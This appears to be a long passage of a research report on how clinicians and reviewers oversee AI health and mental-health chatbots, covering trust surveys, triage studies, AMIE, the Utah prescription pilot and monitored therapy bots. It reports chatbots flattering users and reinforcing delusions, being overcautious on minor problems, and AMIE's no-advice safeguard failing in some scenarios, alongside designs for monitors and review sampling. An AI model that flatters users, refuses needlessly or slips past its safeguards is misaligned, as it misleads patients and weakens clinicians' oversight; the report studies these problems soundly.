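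Some patients use chatbots to check health information from other sources. Alzghaibi (2026), in *Trust and verification in AI-enabled physician chatbots for chronic disease management*, surveyed 475 people in Saudi Arabia with diabetes or high blood pressure. About 55 percent agreed that they used a chatbot to verify health information they found online, and 67 percent were comfortable relying on one alongside professional care. Alzghaibi recruited them from WhatsApp and Facebook support groups, whose members probably see more dubious health claims than most patients do and are more used to looking things up. Asking a chatbot about a dubious claim may well be better than believing it, but people who count on the chatbot to catch errors have less reason to look for errors in its answers.

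### Whether people notice a wrong answer

Adults are becoming more confident that they can tell true from false in what chatbots say. In 2024, 56 percent told KFF they were not confident. By May 2026, that share had fallen to 44 percent. Among people who use AI for health at least monthly, 69 percent were confident, compared with 51 percent of those who use it occasionally or never.

The experiments give little support for that confidence. In Shekar and colleagues' study, lay readers gave the AI's inaccurate answers an average trust rating of 4.06, compared with 3.85 for the doctors' answers and 4.26 for the AI's accurate ones. The readers also judged the inaccurate answers about as complete and satisfactory as the doctors' (3.77 and 3.55). Denecke and Gabarron's participants were better at spotting errors but still didn't do so reliably.

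If a wrong answer seems about as trustworthy as a right one, people who seek a second opinion only when an answer seems doubtful will miss many errors. They would do better to always check answers on certain subjects, for example by asking a pharmacist before changing a medicine, however sensible the chatbot's reply sounds.

### Deciding what care to seek

Reading an answer is easier than getting a useful one. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole process with 1,298 people in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant imagined being a patient in one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They had to choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that led to their choice.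 Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the scenario directly | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care when given the scenario directly |
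|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a chatbot named a relevant condition less than 34.5 percent of the time. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher in the group without a chatbot, so that group named one a little under half the time. The chatbots made no significant difference to the level of care people chose. Overall, about 43 percent of those choices were right, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

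Information was lost in both directions between people and chatbots. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out something the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, but one was correctly told to get emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

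Even when a model mentioned the right condition, participants often didn't pick it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were correct. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 38.7 percent were correct, so their selection improved accuracy only slightly. One participant explained a choice by saying the AI had seemed pretty confident.

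About two thirds of these conversations mentioned a relevant condition, so a clinician who reviewed them could have approved many of the replies without knowing that the patient had settled on a different condition. To avoid that, the reviewer would have to find out what the patient had understood and planned to do.

The participants weren't ill, and a person with a real headache might describe it more accurately, or less accurately if they panicked. All three models are also long out of date. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to have more medical knowledge but think it unclear whether their users will do better. There is some reason for doubt, because the tested models' scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. But a chatbot that asks the right follow-up questions could recover symptoms that a patient leaves out, so current chatbots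 might produce considerably better results.

Most newer tests have not involved patients. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 60 written cases, each in 16 variations, to test a consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The service recommended too little urgency in 52 percent of emergencies, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. It also recommended too much urgency in 64.8 percent of cases that people could have managed at home, according to *CARE-Bench* (2026), a later test of medical chatbots.

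The finding about emergencies appears to conflict with *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, in which the models recognised every emergency when given an ordinary prompt. But that test had only two emergency cases, and results like these can depend heavily on which cases researchers choose and how they word the question. In both tests, chatbots were too cautious about minor problems.

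*CARE-Bench* also gives an example of why users might struggle with a medically reasonable reply. When asked about dizziness, a chatbot gave self-care advice, described when to get urgent help and requested more information, all in one answer. A worried reader and a relaxed one could each read it as support for what they already planned to do.

A larger trial finished in July 2025. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* lists 6,360 participants, randomly assigned to use either the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine. The researchers compare each person's answers with the guess they first made without help, so the trial should show more directly than the British study how much a chatbot changes someone's judgement.

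### Whether using chatbots weakens the wish for a human

People who use AI for health trust it far more than people who don't. In KFF's March poll, 69 percent of those who had used it for physical health trusted it at least a fair amount to give reliable health information, compared with 18 percent of those who hadn't. For mental health, the figures were 62 and 16 percent.

Users appear much warier in West Health's survey, where 33 percent trusted the information, 34 percent distrusted it and 4 percent trusted it strongly. The difference probably comes mostly from the answer options. West Health let people say that they neither trusted nor distrusted AI, and 33 percent did. If most of them had chosen "a fair amount" when given no middle option, the share who trusted AI would have been close to KFF's 69 percent. Much of the trust that KFF measured may therefore be weak.

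KFF found that 69 percent of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it for health information, compared with 18 percent of non-users, but this gap could exist even if trying a chatbot changed nobody's mind. KFF's numbers imply that about a third of all adults trust AI in this way. If they all held that view before trying it, and 61 percent of them then used AI for physical health, compared with 13 percent of everyone else, the gap would be the same. Age or general enthusiasm for technology could also increase both trust and use. And people who gave up on AI after a bad experience more than a year ago count as non-users, which makes the effect of use on trust look more positive than it is.

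Discomfort didn't fall in Pew's polls, but that is only weak evidence that experience has no effect. Monthly use of AI for health rose by 12 percentage points between 2024 and 2026. Even if use caused the whole 51-point gap in trust, that rise would have increased trust among all adults by only about 6 points (0.12 × 51), and bad publicity about AI could easily have cancelled that out.

Trusting a chatbot is also different from not wanting a human to check it. Users follow up less on mental health, even though they trust AI slightly less on that subject. Embarrassment, cost and waiting times therefore seem likelier than trust to explain why people don't follow up. People also act against their stated concerns about privacy. Of those who had entered personal medical information into an AI tool, 65 percent told KFF they were worried about the privacy of that information.

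A randomised experiment could separate the effect of use from the effect of who chooses to use AI. Researchers would recruit people who don't use chatbots for health, then give a random half of them free access and regular encouragement to try one. After six months, they would question everyone in both groups, including people who never tried the chatbot or gave up on it. If the encouragement affects trust only by getting people to use the chatbot, the effect of use on those it persuaded is

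effect = (trust in the encouraged group − trust in the other group) / (share using AI in the encouraged group − share using AI in the other group).

For example, if encouragement raised use from 20 to 60 percent and trust from 25 to 35 percent, the estimated effect of use on trust would be 10 / 40, or 25 percentage points. That would be about half the gap in KFF's poll.

The researchers should measure the wish for a human check in the same way, preferably by offering people a real one. They could let participants send any answer to a clinician and vary how long the review takes or what it costs. If experienced users stopped sending answers about headaches but kept sending answers about antidepressants, they would still want a human check, but for fewer topics. The researchers would have to protect people the trial encouraged to rely on a chatbot, perhaps by having clinicians watch for dangerous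 advice. But they would have to tell participants about that protection, which might make participants trust the chatbot more.

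## How clinicians check AI in diagnosis and general medicine

Hospitals and companies already combine AI with a clinician's check in several ways, mostly to save doctors' time, comply with licensing rules or prevent mistakes. They mention patients' wishes less often. A check that catches errors well may therefore not give patients other things they wanted from a human, such as an examination or a doctor who knows them.

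### A doctor who reads out the chatbot's answers

In the hip replacement consent consultations that Donner and colleagues studied in Berlin, the doctor checked ChatGPT's answers in the same conversation with the patient. After explaining the operation, the doctor typed the patient's questions into ChatGPT word for word, without entering anything about the patient's own case, and read out the replies. The doctor corrected any wrong replies only at the end of the session.

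Ordinary ChatGPT produced wrong or invented material in 15 of its 39 answers, compared with 5 of 52 for the version that drew on the hospital's own document. In four of those five cases, the document had nothing on the subject, so a supervising doctor should be most alert when a patient asks about something the document doesn't cover. The researchers classed three of the 20 errors as alarming, two of which came from the version with the document. In one alarming answer, ChatGPT described taking an X-ray after putting a dislocated hip back in place, but surgeons have to take one beforehand to rule out a fracture.

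The doctors corrected the chatbot's answers only at the end, so patients had wrong information for part of the consultation and may have based further questions on it. In the group with the hospital's document, satisfaction rose after the chatbot answered but before the doctors corrected anything, so the increase is not evidence that the check worked. Outside a study, a doctor could correct each answer immediately.

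This arrangement satisfies most of people's reasons for wanting a human, because the doctor can catch errors, take the patient's history into account, explain the reasoning and take responsibility for the advice. It helps much less with surgeons' lack of time, which is the starting point of Donner's team's case for using AI, though they also asked what patients preferred. Ordinary ChatGPT's replies averaged 283 words, which take about two minutes to read aloud, and a doctor had to be there throughout.

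### Drafting replies to patients' messages

AI can draft replies to messages that patients send through a clinic's online portal. The clinician reads the message and the draft, then edits the draft or writes something else before sending the reply, so the doctor and patient don't have to be free at the same time. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* covered 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. Nineteen percent said they used AI for such drafts, up from 9 percent in 2024. About half of those who considered the tool relevant to their work were using it or expected to within the year.

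Doctors probably use AI drafts because of workload and payment. Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, points out that patients who email for a prescription renewal are asking overworked prescribers to do unpaid work. Seven in ten physicians told the American Medical Association that AI could automate tasks that contribute to burnout. But a doctor who uses drafts to save time also has a reason to read them quickly.

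If the woman who wants to stop her antidepressant wrote to her own clinic, the clinician could look up why she takes it and whether she has relapsed before, and could phone her or ask her to come in. This would meet her need for someone who knows her case and will take responsibility for the advice, as long as the clinician thinks about her and not just about whether the draft reads well.

### An interview with the advice held back

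Google's AMIE takes over more of the consultation. It asks questions, and the patient types the answers. AMIE first takes a general history, then lists possible diagnoses and asks questions that could tell them apart. Finally, it summarises the patient's answers so that the patient can correct them. To distinguish dry skin from scabies in the man with the rash, it might well ask whether anyone else at home is itching, which a doctor couldn't learn from a photograph alone.

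During the interview, a second AI component checks every reply for individual medical advice and rewrites any reply that contains it. The doctor later sees the full transcript, a structured note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a draft message to the patient. The doctor edits the note and the draft as needed, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* reports a test in which actors played patients in 60 scenarios. They went through each scenario three times, once with the AI system AMIE, once with a primary care doctor with only a few years' experience, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers also had to withhold advice and write up a note. Experienced doctors then reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview, and another group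 of physicians graded the results.

| Result (percentage of scenarios) | AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewer gave no individual advice | 90.0 | 71.7 | 91.7 |
| Reviewing doctor accepted the draft message, with or without edits | 93.3 | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| Correct diagnosis came first on the list, as graded by an AI | 81.7 | 53.3 | 63.3 |
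| Graders approved of the overall quality after review | 68.3 | 35.0 | 43.3 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the doctors. They don't normally take a history by text without discussing what it might mean, and the researchers acknowledge that their design probably underestimates clinicians. AMIE, however, was doing exactly the task its developers had built it for. The results are better evidence that an AI can prepare a case for a doctor than that it interviews patients better than doctors do in practice. Actors with a script also can't show how frightened or confused patients would describe their symptoms.

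AMIE's safeguard sometimes failed, too. In six of the 60 scenarios (10 percent), AMIE gave the patient some individual advice during the interview, before any doctor had approved it. The actors playing the patients had been told to press for a diagnosis, as worried patients do. A service that promised "no advice without a doctor" would need a lower failure rate.

The researchers' main motive is legal and professional, since diagnosis and treatment are regulated and a licensed person has to remain accountable for them. They also want to use doctors' time efficiently, and reviewing a case took about 40 percent less time than a full text consultation had in earlier work. The patient gets a second judgement on the answer and a doctor who is responsible for it, but meets that doctor only if the doctor asks to. The actors rated AMIE above the human interviewers for listening and empathy, so patients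 may miss the relationship or the examination more than the doctor's manner.

A clinic that used AMIE might also want to tell patients that the doctor read the whole interview and could reject the proposed diagnosis, because people in Reis and colleagues' experiment rated advice revised by a doctor no higher than advice from a chatbot.

### AI that checks the clinician

At Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, an AI tool called AI Consult checks clinicians' work. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) tested the tool, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Each time a clinician finishes part of the electronic record, such as the symptoms, the diagnosis or the prescription, the AI reviews the record so far. A green tick means it found no problem, and a yellow bell offers a comment the clinician can ignore. A red alert stays on the screen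 until the clinician acknowledges it. In one case, a red alert led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic. The clinician makes every decision, and the patient sees the clinician as usual, without entering anything into the AI or receiving its comments.

In an earlier version of Penda's tool, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback, and they did so in only about 60 percent of visits. Penda then tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable taking it back. Penda also had to limit the red alerts, because clinicians begin to ignore a tool that interrupts them too often. A human who checks a chatbot probably faces the same difficulties, since advice is harder to withdraw once the patient has heard it, and a reviewer who has to look at everything may stop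 looking carefully.

The study compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the tool and others didn't. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. It prevented about 5.5 diagnostic errors per 100 visits, which implies that clinicians without it made a diagnostic error in roughly a third of visits (5.5 ÷ 0.16 = 34 per 100). Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised year of practice, provide most of Penda's care. Clinics that already make fewer errors would probably gain less.

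There is some doubt about how much patients benefited. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. This is a weak test, because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway. The physicians who counted errors worked from written records, so if the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, care could have looked better than it was. Nearly all the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI. More encouragingly, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45 to 35 percent among clinicians who had it, which suggests that they learned from the alerts.

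Penda's stated aim is to reduce errors, but patients also get nearly everything they might want from a human, because they meet a clinician who can examine them, hear about their circumstances and prescribe. Longoni and colleagues found no resistance to AI that only supported a human's decision, so patients might accept this arrangement more readily than one where the AI proposes and the doctor approves. Its limitation is that it needs a clinician for every visit.

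### A chatbot with a doctor on call

Some consumer services let patients decide whether they need a clinician. Doctronic, the company behind Utah's prescription pilot, also runs a free public health chatbot. The user describes a problem, and the chatbot replies without a doctor reviewing the answer. The user can then pay for a video visit with a licensed physician, at $39 according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026), which includes the company's proposal. The physician can give different advice, but only after the user has read the chatbot's answer.

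Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* advertises physicians at any hour, which solves the problem of finding one at 1 a.m. But the woman in the medicine case would still have to doubt the chatbot enough to pay for a second opinion.

Doctronic supports its chatbot with a comparison of 500 urgent-care visits. The chatbot's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of cases, and its treatment plan was in line with the clinician's in 99.2 percent. The company's founders were among the researchers. It makes sense that the treatment plans agreed more often, because different diagnoses can lead to the same treatment, such as rest for two kinds of viral infection. The man with the rash might have needed a different treatment for each diagnosis, since moisturiser doesn't cure scabies.

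The company says the service makes contact with doctors smoother and more efficient, and it presumably also earns money from the visits. Patients who doubt the chatbot can turn to a physician, who can judge the case, prescribe and take responsibility, though a video visit allows only a limited examination.

The American Medical Association found that most physicians assume their patients use AI for health questions and think this is acceptable within limits. They see it as helpful for general questions about health and medicines, but many would rather patients didn't use it for anything that needs clinical judgement. Nearly half would never want patients to use it to interpret radiology or pathology results.

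By that standard, the woman could ask a chatbot what side effects her antidepressant has, but should ask a clinician whether to stop taking it. The distinction is harder to apply in practice because one question easily leads to the other. Physicians know what patients misread, but they also have an interest in remaining the people who interpret results. Their reluctance about scans and pathology still matches the public's wish for human review. Patients who ask a chatbot about a pathology report may do so because they can read the report days before anyone calls them.

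### Withdrawing the doctor in stages

Utah's prescription-renewal pilot with Doctronic is meant to reduce the doctor's role as evidence accumulates. The patient creates an account, verifies their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the prescription with a national pharmacy database, and then the patient answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and whether the drug is working. The system either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a doctor. It can't change the treatment or start a new drug. Medical Economics (2026) reports that patients pay $4 for a renewal and can have a free video visit if the AI doesn't clear their request.

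The system automatically refers a request to a doctor if, for instance, the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose or the patient's answers suggest a complication from the drug. Pharmacists can see which renewals came from an AI.

Under the agreement, clinicians check every renewal for 250 patients before it is issued in the first phase, and every renewal for 1,000 patients after it is issued in the second. They then check only 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. Medical Economics and IT Brief UK instead report that doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a check of 10 percent of cases. The state's letter of April 2026 supports the agreement's version, in which a clinician reviews renewals soon after the AI issues them.

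The difference matters because the approved list has 192 drugs. If doctors check renewals for only the first 250 patients, they will see little more than one patient per drug on average, although some patients renew several drugs. If they instead check 250 renewals in each of the list's nine drug classes, they will check 2,250 before the AI acts alone across the whole list, and will be much more likely to notice problems with a rarely prescribed drug.

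The final phase could also miss rare problems for some time. Suppose the AI mishandles a combination of drugs that comes up ten times a month. If doctors check a random share *s* of renewals, the chance that they see at least one of the ten is

1 − (1 − *s*)¹⁰,

which is 40 percent when they check 5 percent of renewals and 65 percent when they check 10 percent. The system could therefore repeat the mistake for a month or more even if the doctors recognised it every time they saw it. Choosing more cases that involve unusual drugs or several medicines would help without adding to the total.

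### What the Utah results show so far

After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal for 72 percent of requests and referred the other 28 percent to a doctor. The first doctor to review the recommended renewals agreed with 91 percent of them. For the other 9 percent, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results, TechTarget reports. Doctors considered 31 percent of the AI's referrals too cautious.

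Out of every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed six or seven that the first doctor wanted to look into further (72 × 0.09), and it referred about nine that a doctor thought it could have renewed (28 × 0.31). Erring towards caution is sensible but still carries risk, because someone who can't get an antidepressant renewed in time may go without it. The free video visit should reduce that risk.

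Doctronic also reports that either the first or a second doctor found the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of cases. This measure is generous because the second doctor reviewed only cases where the first had asked for more information, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Doctors disagree with one another, and some of the first reviewers were probably overcautious, but a fairer test would also give a second doctor some of the renewals the first had approved.

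Both figures are also weakened because the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected. If a patient forgot to mention a new medicine and it wasn't in the pharmacy database, the AI and the doctor could agree and both be wrong. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to the patient's record from an in-person provider, and compares the advantages with the information prescribers usually have when they renew a drug. That comparison is fair for judging whether the AI is worse than current practice, but it matters less to a patient who wants a doctor because the doctor knows their history.

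About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the AI's disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers found that people deliberately trying to manipulate the system might exploit weaknesses in it. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Because a doctor was approving every renewal, the absence of serious incidents is weak evidence of how the AI would perform alone.

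Adam Oskowitz, one of the company's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests now that doctors have found it too cautious. That could spare patients unnecessary delays, but the earlier agreement rate would no longer apply to the system in use. Doctors would need to review a new set of cases after any substantial change.

The agreement lists how often the AI agrees with doctors as a benchmark but doesn't set a score it has to reach before review is relaxed. For Legion, another company that renews prescriptions with AI, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98 percent agreement at one stage of the pilot and more than 99 percent at the next. Doctronic's 91 and 97 percent would both fall short, though the two pilots may not count agreement in the same way.

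### The dispute over the pilot

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the program immediately. It argued that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. The AI partly addresses this objection by asking about side effects and whether the drug is working. But a system that can only renew or refer is poorly suited to detecting when a better drug has become available. An overworked doctor who approves a renewal without speaking to the patient may also miss this. The agreement does require patients to see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

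The state refused, and officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already operating safely because a physician reviewed every decision. This is a good defence of the first phase, but the board was also worried about what would happen once that review ended. The state has since formed a working group with the board, and Fierce Healthcare reports that it has begun an independent review of results that had come from Doctronic's own physicians. This partly addresses Mello's concern, described in Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, that the state had no plans for an independent evaluation.

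Utah extended the approach in October 2026 by adding three pilots, for initial acne prescriptions, refills and pelvic floor care plans, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the acne service, from Nolla Health, starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review. An initial prescription is a bigger step than a renewal because no doctor has already decided that the patient has the condition or should take the drug. It is also closer to the case of the man with the rash, who needs a diagnosis before treatment.

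### What the patient still gets

The motives in Utah are to improve access, cut costs and reduce workload. Doctronic says in its proposal that all but five of the state's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of their area, and that people miss doses when prescription renewals take too long. Oskowitz told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he hopes to hand over many other routine tasks to AI, including ordering tests and analysing the results.

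A patient who mainly doubts the AI's accuracy gets a real check in the first phase and a record of past performance in later ones. That record is less useful to someone who worries about being an exception, as uniqueness neglect would predict. A patient who wants someone to be answerable is harder to satisfy. The state has agreed not to discipline a Doctronic clinician merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI authorised, though injured patients can still sue. IT Brief UK reports that the company's malpractice insurance covers the AI itself. The insurance could compensate injured patients, but in the final phase the doctor named on the prescription may never have seen the patient's request.

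The design explicitly provides for patient preference in one way, by letting patients ask for a physician at any point. The proposal says this is partly for people who prefer human judgement. In the second phase, Doctronic is also supposed to record how often patients ask. If asking is easy and free, that figure will show how many people want a doctor when they have a prescription to renew, which polls can't. It will probably underestimate how many people in the wider population want a doctor, because those who feel strongly about it are unlikely to sign up for an AI renewal.

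## How humans and chatbots share mental health care

Services that combine chatbots with human care mostly let the AI reply at once and give people other work, such as reading conversations afterwards or responding to alarms. They do so because someone who tells a chatbot at one in the morning that they can't stop crying expects a reply within seconds, while a prescription renewal can usually wait a few hours for a doctor's approval.

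### Why clinicians rarely approve each message

The labour required is only one obstacle to having people check chatbot conversations. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coach from Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with therapists. Clients had 352,649 conversations with it over about ten months, or roughly 1,160 a day. If each took five minutes to read, a dozen people on eight-hour shifts could read a day's conversations afterwards, which a company with a network of 25,000 clinicians could probably arrange. Approving every reply before it was sent would be much harder, because a reviewer would have to be free whenever a client typed. Scult and colleagues also doubt that anyone could read so many mostly harmless conversations attentively.

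Simulations also support the concern that danger can build up over a conversation. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, had a language model play users with conditions such as depression, mania and psychosis in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. The chatbots' concerning behaviour increased as the conversations went on, fastest when the simulated user had mania or psychosis. Some of that increase comes from the design, since the simulated users were told to provoke a failure. Newer chatbots have also replaced those tested. But the researchers' explanation is plausible. Sympathy that would comfort most people can, when repeated, strengthen a delusion or make someone dependent on the chatbot, even if no single reply looks wrong.

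Grow Therapy's reviewers similarly found that its coach increasingly took real clients' side in quarrels with other people, partly because its memory held so much of the client's account. After the company shortened the history available to the coach, the coach's scores for avoiding flattery improved. But a coach with a shorter memory could forget an earlier warning sign, so whatever monitors the conversation for danger may need a longer memory than the coach has.

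### AI suggestions for a human supporter

AI can also help a human write replies, so that the person seeking support never talks to a chatbot. *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes HAILEY, a writing aid built for users of TalkLife, a website where people without clinical training support one another. If someone posts that their job is getting more stressful every day and a supporter types "Don't worry! I'm there for you," HAILEY might suggest replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!" and asking whether the person has talked to their boss. The supporter can accept, rewrite or ignore the suggestions before sending the reply.

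The researchers gave 300 TalkLife supporters brief training in empathy, then asked each to answer ten existing posts. A randomly chosen group could use HAILEY. Other TalkLife users preferred that group's replies 47 percent of the time and the replies written without AI 37 percent of the time, and otherwise found them equal. An automatic empathy score rose about 20 percent, from a low 1.48 to 1.77 on a scale from 0 to 6. Supporters who found such replies hard to write gained more, averaging 1.74 with HAILEY and 1.25 without.

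Nobody in distress received these replies, so the trial shows that supporters expressed more empathy but not that anyone felt better. The researchers also left out posts about suicide and self-harm. In real use, a person would still have chosen to write to the recipient. But Rubin and colleagues' results suggest that telling recipients AI had helped might cancel some of the gain.

Later systems offer suggestions to clinicians. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, a 2026 review, describes a structured test in which one such system recommended suitable next treatments for bipolar depression about as often as experts did, and poor treatments less often than community clinicians did. The review still recommends using language models for documentation and preliminary case summaries rather than unsupervised decisions, because they have been inconsistent when a case requires follow-up.

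### A therapy chatbot with staff reading its replies

Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, writes its own replies, and staff read them afterwards. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) tested it with 210 US adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another four.

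National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that after eight weeks, scores on a standard depression questionnaire had fallen by an average of 7.93 points among Therabot's users and 4.22 points among people on the waiting list. Anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot (d = 0.84 and 0.82 after four weeks). The trial's best-known figure, a 51 percent reduction in depression symptoms, includes improvement that would have happened without Therabot. The waiting-list results suggest that this was more than half of the total. The remaining benefit is still worthwhile, but a waiting list is an easy comparison because the people on it receive nothing.

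Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. Participants sent Therabot an average of 260 messages each. If it answered each message once, staff read about 27,600 replies and corrected about one in 2,100.

The 15 safety interventions amount to one for every seven users, if nobody needed more than one. That is a lot for a trial that excluded people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, 2026). A public service that admitted everyone would presumably need to intervene more often. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that Therabot's users were also more active at times such as the middle of the night. A service that promises immediate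 help therefore has to pay staff to work overnight.

The trial tested the chatbot and its staff together, so its results may not hold for a chatbot alone. Heinz told Dartmouth that no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully on its own in mental health. Yet most of the 21 chatbot projects that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed had no human monitoring while people used them. Clinicians did supervise one of them, Limbic Care, which was part of group therapy in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The reviewers think reading every conversation, as Therabot's team did, is unlikely to be practical on a large scale.

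### Before the first appointment

Intake means gathering information before treatment begins. A chatbot can ask what is troubling the person, go through a standard questionnaire and write a summary for the therapist to read before the first session. Intake is easier for a human to check than live support, because the therapist has time to review the summary and can ask the client about anything that seems wrong. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* reports encouraging accuracy for clinical interviews that use generative AI.

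A good intake depends on asking enough questions, which general chatbots didn't do well in 2024. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues gave 17 therapists and several chatbots the same two scripted clients. On average, the therapists asked for more detail 6.6 times and made 3.0 suggestions, while the chatbots asked 3.4 times and made 7.4 suggestions. A system built for intake should do better, as AMIE's medical interviews show.

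A chatbot can also miss an emergency during intake. Olisaeloka and colleagues report that HopeBot, an earlier chatbot that took users through a depression questionnaire, responded to simulated suicidal messages with generic reassurance instead of directing the user to emergency care. If a client wrote such a message on a Friday night, the therapist might not see it until Monday.

After intake, many people wait weeks or months for a therapist. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a trial in which patients waiting for NHS talking therapy in London could use a chatbot called Wysa. Over 12 weeks, depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. But the trial had only 76 participants, 30 of whom dropped out, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Fewer than one in six invited patients agreed to take part.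 Some who declined may have objected to joining a trial rather than to using a chatbot.

### Exercises between sessions

Grow Therapy's coach is for people who already have a therapist. Psychologists wrote its instructions, which allow it to help clients practise skills from therapy but not to diagnose, recommend medicines or handle a crisis. If the woman in the medicine case asked it whether she could stop her antidepressant, it should tell her to ask her clinician, and give her a link to message them.

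A second language model checks each client message for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis or violence at home. If the concern is mild, the coach asks whether the client is safe and suggests where to find support. If it is serious, the software pauses the conversation, displays the number of the US suicide and crisis line, 988, and alerts the therapist, who decides whether to restore access. Therapists can also read their clients' conversations at any time and switch the coach off.

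A separate AI evaluator scores every conversation for quality. Psychologists and social workers then read a selection, prioritizing safety alerts and choosing more of the low-scoring and unusually long conversations. Reviewers confirmed poor quality about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations, since they would otherwise have little chance of finding what the evaluator misses.

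There is less evidence that the coach helps clients. Scult and colleagues report that clients' language became more positive or hopeful in 61.9 percent of conversations, but an AI made that judgement and there was no comparison group. Most of the researchers work for the company or advise it. Still, the arrangement clearly appeals to people who want a human who knows them, because their own therapist receives the alert.

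MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) points out that many people in therapy already use chatbots without any such arrangement. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend, and later died by suicide. Her therapist could have acted but didn't know what she had written.

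### When a general chatbot calls for help

ChatGPT has no therapist to alert, so OpenAI lets adult users nominate another adult instead. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the nominee has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and encourages the user to get in touch first. A small team of trained reviewers then assesses the situation, and OpenAI aims to complete this review within an hour. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short message that says self-harm came up and asks them to check in, but doesn't include any of the conversation.

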